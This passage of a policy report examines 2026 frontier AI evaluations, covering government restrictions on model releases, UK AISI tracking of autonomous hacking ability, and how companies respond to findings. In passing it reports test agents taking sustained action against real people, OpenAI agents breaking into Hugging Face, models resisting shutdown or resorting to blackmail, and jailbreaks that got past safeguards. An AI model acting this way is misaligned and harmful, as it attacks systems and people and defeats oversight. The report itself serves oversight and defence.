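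It is much less clear that the action lowered the risk. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from older models that stayed available, and the action mostly hurt ordinary users and defenders. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Its comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Officials had to consider what else the method might make possible, since Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Briefly halting access to find out was a reasonable precaution. Cutting off every user for 19 days is harder to justify, though some of that time went into building and testing the new classifier.

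The government hadn't published a decision rule that said how bad a jailbreak has to be before it steps in, or what a company has to show to get its model back. Anthropic acknowledges that neither companies nor governments have an agreed standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting one that would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
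- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

These are sensible questions, and the comparison with older models would answer the first. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit if most jailbreaks scored low on it. A government that wants to rely on the scale should help set the cut-offs and have its own testers do some of the scoring.

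### GPT-5.6: the restriction came first

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. According to Quartz (2026), the request to do so came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, which wanted time to test new models' security. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the limits to be so tight, or officials to have to approve each customer.

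OpenAI's own tests hadn't produced a result that required this. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, had stayed below the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI went along with the request but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others.

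CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

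The restriction therefore came before most of the government's testing and can't have been a response to it. Officials slowed the release to get time for an evaluation, and the evaluation then helped to end the restriction. This is a reasonable use of a test, and close to Anthropic's rule that protection stays on until testers can rule out the danger. But nobody has published what result would have kept GPT-5.6 restricted for longer, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay would have ended after two weeks whatever the tests found.

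Both accounts of the green light can be true. OpenAI was legally free to release the model whenever it liked, but the government had switched off a rival's flagship model two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had a strong reason to treat a request as an order. The problem with an informal release condition is that nobody is accountable for it, because officials who never granted permission don't have to explain why they thought the testing was good enough.

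The benefit to defenders is also uncertain. The 20 companies had the model for 13 days before the public did, which would help if they run power grids or maintain widely used software, but OpenAI didn't disclose who they were or what they do.

### Bills after the November elections

Some members of Congress want to replace these improvised arrangements with law, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask what evaluation work CAISSI still does and whether changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. They will probably also ask companies how they test models before release. Even if no bill passes, hearings on these questions could give evaluation results to people who currently can't see them.

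A draft bill that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would go furthest in giving tests legal force. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The government could then use an evaluation to keep a model off the market without relying on export controls.

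The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, raises the question of which level of government should use evaluation results. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main ways state officials learn about test results. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

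Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. If an evaluator found the same ability in a controlled test before it had harmed anyone, that finding couldn't trigger the shutdown power.

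## Risk monitoring: tracking capabilities and warning those who must prepare

Risk monitoring means testing AI models repeatedly to track how fast their dangerous abilities are growing. It produces a trend, such as how quickly models are getting better at hacking, or a warning that a model can do something new. Most of its users work outside the AI industry: security agencies, companies that run power grids or phone networks, health authorities, and the engineers who maintain widely used software. Although they can't change the model, they can prepare for attackers who use it, so an evaluation can be useful even when no release or law depends on it.

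An operator that fixes the vulnerabilities in its network is safer whichever model an attacker uses, whereas one company's safeguards don't protect against a rival's model or a stolen copy. The drawback of relying on preparation is that thousands of organisations have to act.

### What METR and the AI Security Institute want to achieve

METR says its mission is to publish evidence about AI capabilities, risks and mitigations "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Its theory of change starts from the worry that an AI catastrophe could take the world by surprise. METR therefore keeps trying to determine how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, and does whatever research it needs to continue doing so. It tries to be neutral, even boring, and to explain rather than persuade.

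This could reduce risk mainly in an indirect way, by helping governments respond to AI in an informed way. Governments may become much more willing to act than they are now, and METR wants trusted experts with few conflicts of interest to be available when that happens. METR also hopes to find problems that companies have missed in their own safety measures. If an AI system causes a serious scare, METR wants people to hear about the incident and analyse it properly.

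This account names no official and no date, so it falls short of a full statement like the one about the energy ministry. There is still good reason to start measuring before the results have a user. The evidence may go unused for years, but if political will does grow, nobody will be able to go back and collect several years of comparable measurements.

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never intended to claim that it provides meaningful oversight, and its top priority is to develop methods that governments, companies or other testers can use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) adds a more ambitious plan to assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems and combine the findings into regular public assessments of the whole industry. METR worries more about loss of control than about misuse, but its measurements of the length of tasks that models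 can complete are relevant to both.

Neutral evidence can support almost any plan. *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, who found that techno-optimists cited METR's chart to claim that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety cited it as evidence of coming disaster. If METR campaigned for a policy, it would probably lose the trust of one of these groups, so the ambiguity may be worth accepting. But someone else then has to explain what the chart means to those who must prepare, such as grid operators.

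The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates models for governments. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of the most advanced systems. It lists government preparedness as one benefit and calls repeat testing essential for tracking capabilities so that governments can revise their response. To keep up with new models, AISI planned to start with automated tests that take a week or two, including the report, and to bring in experts and human participants only when the quick results looked worrying.

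AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and that it works with organisations such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC publishes advice to businesses and can base that advice on AISI's results.

### Who should report to whom

The 2024 US proposal for a central reporting office would do this for all dual-use capabilities. The policy researchers behind it interviewed 66 experts and borrowed the basic idea from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. Their system for coordinated disclosure has three roles:

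- Finders discover the capability. They can be developers, hired evaluators, government testers or independent researchers.
- A coordinator, preferably a government office, collects the reports, decides which are serious and passes them on.
- Defenders act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies and outside businesses such as firms that make DNA to order.

In one of the proposal's scenarios, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA checks the evaluation, and defenders can then use the model to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. For a biological capability, the health department might lead, and DNA synthesis companies could improve how they screen orders for dangerous sequences.

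The researchers wanted to give defenders as much time as possible. They concluded that the system works only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or don't have access to a model that has it. Defenders get no head start if everyone knows that an openly available model has a dangerous capability.

Governments have since built parts of what the proposal described. The Treasury-led clearinghouse in the June 2026 executive order resembles the proposed coordinator, but it handles only software flaws. California's Office of Emergency Services collects risk summaries and incident reports from large developers. The proposal would have strengthened federal reporting rules that came from Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked. None of the newer American channels is an obvious place for a university researcher to report that a free design tool helps people make pathogens.

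Britain comes closer, at least for cyberattacks, because AISI finds the capability and the NCSC passes on the warning. The British and American institutes also work together. In July 2026 they jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, so its score is a better guide to what ordinary criminals can do than a restricted model's score.

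### Measuring hacking ability

AISI's cyber measurements are the clearest case so far of monitoring that led to official warnings. Its basic measure is a time horizon, like METR's. AISI estimates how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. From a model's success rates, it then works out the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

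AISI then fits a curve to the best models' results over time. If the horizon doubles every d months, a model with horizon H₀ today will have a successor t months later with a horizon of:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which makes it about 2.8 times as long each year. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which makes it about 5.9 times as long each year.

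The difference is large for someone planning defences. Growing from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, which is 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster. A company planning to replace its old equipment over three years would finish just in time under the first estimate and about a year late under the second.

Even the second estimate was too slow. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's six longest tasks, each about eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 was also well above both trends. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

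The February estimate was fairly robust in other ways. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's figures for general software tasks imply 4.2 months. But planners need to know how long the next doubling will take, and all of these calculations describe past ones.

AISI also measures whether models can carry out a whole attack, using practice networks called cyber ranges. *The Last Ones* is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5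 in 3.

This range was an easy target because it had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Which officials acted

Ministers responded within about a week of Anthropic announcing Mythos. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, the science secretary and the security minister said that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

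Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited the same evaluation and told them to assess the risk from frontier models and take appropriate action. The letter had more force than the ministers' request because the operators already have legal duties on security and Ofcom said it would check on their progress.

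On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement to financial firms. In its version, the FCA warned that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do, at higher speed and lower cost. According to Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), the statement created no new requirements but signalled how the FCA expects firms to apply existing ones. This statement is harder to connect to a particular test, because the whole industry was discussing Mythos by then.

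On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, and the NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In that post, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that he also advised them to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, repair or monitor.

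So officials clearly received the results and passed the warning on, but the risk falls only if companies then change their systems. Sign-ups to Early Warning after the April letter, or the time companies take to install repairs, would be better evidence of such changes than another letter.

The message also changed as officials repeated it. Ministers called Mythos "substantially" more capable than earlier models, while Ofcom wrote "incrementally". The ministers also said that capabilities were doubling every 4 months, but AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months. They may have used a newer figure or rounded, though a 4-month doubling time means 8-fold growth over a year, compared with 5.9-fold at 4.7 months. Evaluators who want officials to repeat a number accurately should probably write a sentence that they can copy.

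### When models outgrow the tests

To report a trend, evaluators need tests that the best models sometimes fail. By May 2026, AISI's hacking tasks were almost too easy for this. The longest took 12 hours, only six took eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of those. METR had the same problem with its software tasks, and said that month that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

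AISI continued its trend by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and performance was still improving at that point. A reader who sees only the trend may not realise that an attacker with a larger token budget would do better.

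With Zero Energy, AISI tried to get ahead of the models again. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security than *The Last Ones* and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

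Such a range takes five months to build. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models' time horizon roughly doubles in that period, so a test that is slightly too hard when the engineers start will be about right, or already too easy, when they finish. Because results jumped from no successes to all successes, Zero Energy also shows when models passed a certain level but gives little information about how fast they got there.

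Evaluators could still learn something from a test for years after every model passes it, by tracking the cost and speed of runs. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Falling cost matters to defenders because criminals can afford to try a $168 attack against many companies.

They can also make the range more like a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no staff watching for intruders, and no cloud services. AISI also switched off some Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A range with a human or AI security team would be harder to attack, and testing on it would show what most large companies want to know, which is whether models can break into a network that a security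 team is watching. But realism makes a range slower to build, and real defenders behave differently each time, which makes results harder to compare.

Monitoring can also stop. In August 2026 AISI reported that its test agents, which had internet access for a cyber evaluation, had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response and resumed most of its work around the start of October. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it was still in force at the start of September, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra.

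### How much time a warning gives

A warning is useful only if defenders can prepare before attackers have the ability. Let L be the time from a model's release until ordinary attackers can get something equivalent, E the time the evaluators need to test the model and publish, and P the time defenders need to prepare. The warning comes early enough if:

E + P < L

AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind the best models, and Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, and the Zero Energy result came out about three months later, on 1 December. That left defenders one to three months before open-weight models were likely to catch up. In that time, a company can take unneeded services off the internet and perhaps learn to install patches within hours, but it is unlikely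 to replace a factory's old control system.

Evaluators can shorten E somewhat. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published less than three weeks later. Evaluators cannot change P, and only developers and governments can lengthen L, by restricting access or protecting the weights.

Defenders gain much more time if they act on the trend. An operator who acted on AISI's April warning had about nine months until January 2027, the earliest date on this estimate for an open model like Astra. But the operator had to spend money when the evidence covered only weakly defended networks. The extra time is the strongest practical argument for monitoring, since defenders can't work out from a test of a single model how long they have until the next one.

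In biology, health authorities may have to act on the trend before there is proof that novices can complete every step, because vaccine factories and disease surveillance take years to build. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. However, the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear improvement in novices' ability to finish the laboratory steps.

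L is also based on the assumption that attackers are ordinary criminals who wait for an open model. A state that steals the weights doesn't have to wait, and some attackers may already have what they need. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

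Defenders lack more than time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, as Haigh acknowledged, only the urgency of his advice was new. A company that has ignored the same advice for ten years may have had enough warnings but too few engineers, or customers who won't tolerate interruptions. AI could also add to the work, because models that find flaws faster will give everyone more patches to install. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* describes the NCSC's warning about this.

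Some of the help therefore has to be practical. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats, and Futurescot reports on a government plan to use advanced AI to identify and respond to cyber risks across the country. If the plan works, it would protect even small companies that never read evaluations.

### False alarms

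The damage from a false alarm depends on how people respond. If AISI has overestimated the danger, a company that followed the NCSC's advice will still have backups, fewer exposed systems and better passwords, all of which protect it against ordinary criminals. A false biological alarm could do far more damage, for example if it led a government to buy medicines it didn't need or restrict useful research. As with developers' safeguards, less burdensome steps need less evidence to justify them. Repeated false alarms also lead people to ignore later warnings.

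The NCSC handled this reasonably well in December, giving security managers something to act on without claiming more than the test could support. Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

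A monitor can also be wrong in the other direction. AISI's first estimate of 8 months was more reassuring than what followed, and anyone who planned around it lost time. Monitors could reduce both errors by publishing a range, such as the earliest and latest dates a given ability might become widely available, and by saying what result would make them change it.

### Publishing or reporting privately

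Published results reach attackers as well as defenders. Someone who reads that an AI model can take over a company network for $168 learns that the attempt is worth making and which model to try. AISI's results came from models without their usual safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account can't simply repeat them. But reading about them may encourage people to look for a jailbreak or wait for an open model.

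In computer security, private reporting works because the finder has to tell only the maker of the faulty program, whose repair fixes the flaw for everyone. A dangerous AI capability has no such repair, and the people who have to prepare for better AI hacking include every company in the country. Nobody can brief all of them in secret. The case for publishing general trends is therefore strong, because most defenders would otherwise hear nothing and attackers learn roughly what they would learn from using the models themselves.

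Private reporting suits problems that a few people can fix. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the engineers who maintain it should hear first. Health agencies and DNA makers should likewise be the first to hear about a sensitive biological finding. The 2024 proposal would have a coordinator decide who hears first in each case, to warn defenders before the information becomes public.

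The choice also depends on who has access to the model. If only a few companies do, evaluators can publish a general warning with little danger and keep the methods secret. If anyone can download the model, attackers can use published findings the same day, so defenders should get a private warning first if they can still act on it. Publication should follow soon after, because attackers can run their own tests on an open model.

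As with the White House's secret testing framework, outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on a private report. A monitor can limit this problem by announcing that it has sent a private warning, what kind of organisation received it, and when it will publish more. Software researchers often set a publication deadline so that a company can't delay acting on a report indefinitely, and a deadline would put similar pressure on an agency warned about a dangerous capability.

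## Do evaluation results change what companies and governments do?

Memorable cases can't show how often evaluation results change decisions. People remember cases like OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra because somebody acted, and they hear much less about findings that led to nothing. Measuring the rate requires starting with the findings and checking what followed each one.

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues did this for third-party evaluators in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026.

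### What followed 1,120 findings

One study collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

They then narrowed the list to serious problems that a particular company could have dealt with. A finding had to be adverse, rest on empirical evidence and concern a model or developer that readers could identify. It also had to describe what could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. A test showing that a named model helps novices plan an attack would presumably qualify, unlike a general warning about AI-assisted attacks. The narrowed list had 211 findings, 179 of which also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

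The researchers looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. They counted only specific measures that were in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. The researchers found such a response in 25 cases and none in the other 154 (86%).

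Judging hazards by the companies' own frameworks was sensible, because a company can't dismiss a hazard named in its own policy as easily as it can dispute an outsider's idea of danger.

Casper and colleagues documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. Some of this is to be expected, because many evaluations only aim to warn. For example, British ministers' letter to businesses about Claude Mythos was the kind of response that monitoring is meant to prompt from officials, though nobody had to obey it. The American export controls on Claude Fable 5 were binding, but they may not be the study's one binding case, because they followed a report from Amazon, which isn't a kind of organisation the study covered.

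### What the figures can and cannot show

Some of the 154 findings probably led to fixes that nobody announced. A company may repair a weakness quietly because an announcement would tell attackers where to look. Anthropic, for example, has little reason to announce it each time it strengthens its classifiers against a jailbreak. A company may also announce a new filter without saying whose finding prompted it.

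*Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has a similar limitation. It notes that relying on public documents probably led it to underestimate what companies do. It suggests adding evidence from surveys, interviews, incident reports and enforcement actions. Someone could also ask the companies what happened to each of the 154 findings, though a company's unsupported claim to have fixed a problem would be weak evidence too.

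If companies responded to at least half of the 179 findings, they must have dealt with at least 65 (42%) of the 154 that have no public response without announcing it. That is possible if many of the findings were jailbreaks, which engineers can patch routinely. It would be less likely for findings about a model's abilities, because companies usually respond to those by limiting access or adding a new layer of safeguards, and users tend to notice such changes.

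Recent findings also had less time to draw a response. One from August 2026 had less than four months before the study came out, while one from 2023 had about three years. Analyzing findings more than a year old separately would remove most of this problem.

The percentage also depends on coding choices. One coder may consider a new filter a proportionate response, while another considers it a token one. Coders also have to decide when two findings are distinct, since five reports of the same ignored weakness could count as one ignored finding or five. Casper co-wrote proposals for wider access and stricter auditing, and the study's conclusion supports them. That doesn't make the coding wrong, but it gives sceptics a good reason to recode a sample.

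Other errors could make the companies look better than they are, because a company can document a specific, credited fix that doesn't work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that after AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had addressed the issue. OpenAI also said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI couldn't properly test that version before release, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

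The four companies whose chatbots GAO covertly tested all sent written responses describing their work to strengthen safeguards, MeriTalk reports. A general statement like that wouldn't meet the study's definition, because it doesn't link each change to a specific weakness. GAO withheld its prompts and methods from the published report, so outsiders can't check whether the same approach still works.

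Even when a fix is credited to a finding, the company may have planned it anyway. The study also leaves out what companies do about their own tests. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its internal tests, for example, so the count would not include that decision. The figures are therefore weak evidence on whether evaluation in general changes decisions. But they do show that an outside evaluator who publishes a serious finding shouldn't expect the company to say publicly how it responded.

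### How other industries make companies respond

Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies would respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms modelled on those industries. These would give evaluators access, require companies to respond and fix problems, and ensure that someone verifies the fixes and follows up later.

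Officials can be required to respond to a recommendation without being required to follow it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation. The transportation secretary has 90 days to respond to each one and must give reasons for rejecting it. The board can't order the change, but the response lets it know whether its advice was considered.

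AI companies do respond to a body with legal powers. In November 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reported on ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), all ten had improved how they handle personal data or promised to, and the office is monitoring whether they keep their promises.

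The figures of ten out of ten and 25 out of 179 aren't directly comparable, because the office counted promises as well as changes and was reporting on its own work. Rewriting a privacy policy is also much easier for a company than withholding a flagship model. Still, the office could cite particular articles of the law that each company risked breaking, which a university group that finds a jailbreak usually can't do.

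That is partly because AI lacks agreed standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says that audits need meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Without a standard, a company and an official can accept the same finding and still disagree about whether it calls for action, as Anthropic and the US government did over Fable 5. The paper also notes that in many industries rigorous oversight began only after major disasters.

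### The case for abandoning evaluations

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, thinks the work of METR, Apollo Research and AISI does harm. The adviser wants it to get no further investment and thinks it might be right to stop it altogether. The argument has five premises:

1. Evaluations reduce risk only if someone has to act on the results.
2. No law imposes such a duty.
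3. Evaluation work takes money and people away from campaigning for such a law.
4. Testing makes the public prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe.
5. Evaluators depend on the companies they test.

Evaluation results can matter even when no one is required to act on them. The Belfer study found 25 company responses to significant findings, and officials took up 40 findings, though they almost never took binding action. Power companies and software engineers can also use a warning to protect themselves without any law. But voluntary action is evidently unreliable, so a duty to act would make most evaluations much more useful.

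People who replied to the adviser online offered a different defence of evaluators, which is that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody yet knows how to run. If evaluators and working methods already exist, a law only has to make cooperation compulsory. This defence is reasonable, but it means that much of the benefit of today's evaluations depends on laws that may not come.

The adviser knew of no company that had ever been required to act because of an outside evaluation. The events of 2026 weaken that claim. In June, the export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 after outside researchers got past its safeguards. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are a less convincing counterexample because they came before most of the government's testing.

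Several people also replied that laws on AI already exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a South Korean framework law. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluations of models that pose systemic risk. Illinois has since added a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with it, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, as Tam explains in *United States*, an overview of the new American rules.

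Some laws now require testing, and others will soon require audits, but hardly any require a specific action after a bad result. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model, but it doesn't have to. In California, a company has to follow its own safety framework, so it is legally required to act on a bad result only if it committed to doing so in that framework. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes both the California and New York laws as building on this self-regulation.

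A company can weaken a duty of that kind by rewriting its framework. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The adviser is therefore still mostly right that nobody has to act on evaluation results, although some companies now have to produce them.

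The claim that evaluations displace campaigning is harder to check. The adviser says evaluation organisations attract people who worry about extinction but would rather not say so in public. That may be true of some, but the adviser gives no figures. A security engineer who enjoys building test networks might never have wanted to lobby legislators. ControlAI itself still uses test results, such as findings from a group called Palisade on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's results on models that resort to blackmail. One person who largely agreed with the adviser questioned which tests were funded, and thought the money for METR and Apollo would have done more good at a group like Palisade.

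Evaluations could also displace rules, because politicians can cite them as a reason not to regulate. In late September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document promising to monitor their AI systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document was a sign that there would be no government regulation for now. But some of the bipartisan proposals in Congress would make independent audits and pre-release tests mandatory. Legislators can more easily require such audits and tests because people already know how to do some of them.

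The adviser also thinks evaluators have the burden of proof backwards, because they let a company carry on until someone shows that its model is dangerous, even though leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. One person replied that common-law countries allow whatever the law doesn't forbid, so campaigners have to persuade legislators in any case. The same person compared AI with medicines in the United States, where companies could once sell almost anything as a drug. By 1962 they had to prove that a drug was safe and effective, but only after earlier, weaker laws and a public outcry over a disaster.

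But the decision rule determines who bears the burden, regardless of which test is used. Anthropic's 2025 rule put the burden on the company by requiring stronger protections even when a test was inconclusive. The adviser's objection is a good reason to improve the rules rather than to give up testing.

### Who runs and funds the tests

There is better data for the charge that evaluators depend on the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) covers every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its risks. It identifies who ran each evaluation and who funded them. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 were run by outside evaluators. Many of these outside evaluators work with more than one developer, and some get money from a developer they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of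 philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

These figures cover only what developers chose to cite and what evaluators and funders disclosed. If a university group tests a public model without the company's help, its report may never appear in a system card, so outsiders probably do more than a third of all testing. Undisclosed payments, however, would make evaluators look more independent than they are. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses stricter terms than most companies do, reserving "third-party" for independent evaluators and calling contracted ones "second-party".

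Evaluators depend on companies for more than money. Companies hold the models, logs and data, so according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), they largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it.

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators often have only black-box access, which means they can send requests to a model and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but can't see inside it or retrain it. They also usually have days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

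Testers who are short of time can't rerun a failed test or build a better one, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. They can also overestimate one, because they lack the context to recognise a misleading result. Limited access can therefore make a result wrong even when the evaluator is honest.

Readers often can't tell how limited the access was. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power and time. Only three gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts.

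Contracts can also stop evaluators from warning others about risks. METR's chief executive said in an interview that some of its earlier work was under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no formal authority to tell anyone if it found something concerning. METR now labels its evaluations according to whether the developer took part. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships, and an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. The adviser reports hearing from insiders that evaluators who publicly criticise a company would lose their access. Nobody can check this anonymous claim, but companies do have the power to withdraw access.

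The adviser also objected that many evaluators used to work for AI companies, and that some have since left to join one. One person replied that financial regulators likewise hire from banks because few others have the expertise, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do. The adviser answered that organisations conceal a lot of what they do, so personal and professional ties are useful evidence even when they aren't proof. Both points seem fair. Having worked for an AI company doesn't show that an evaluator softened a finding, but outsiders would seldom know if one had.

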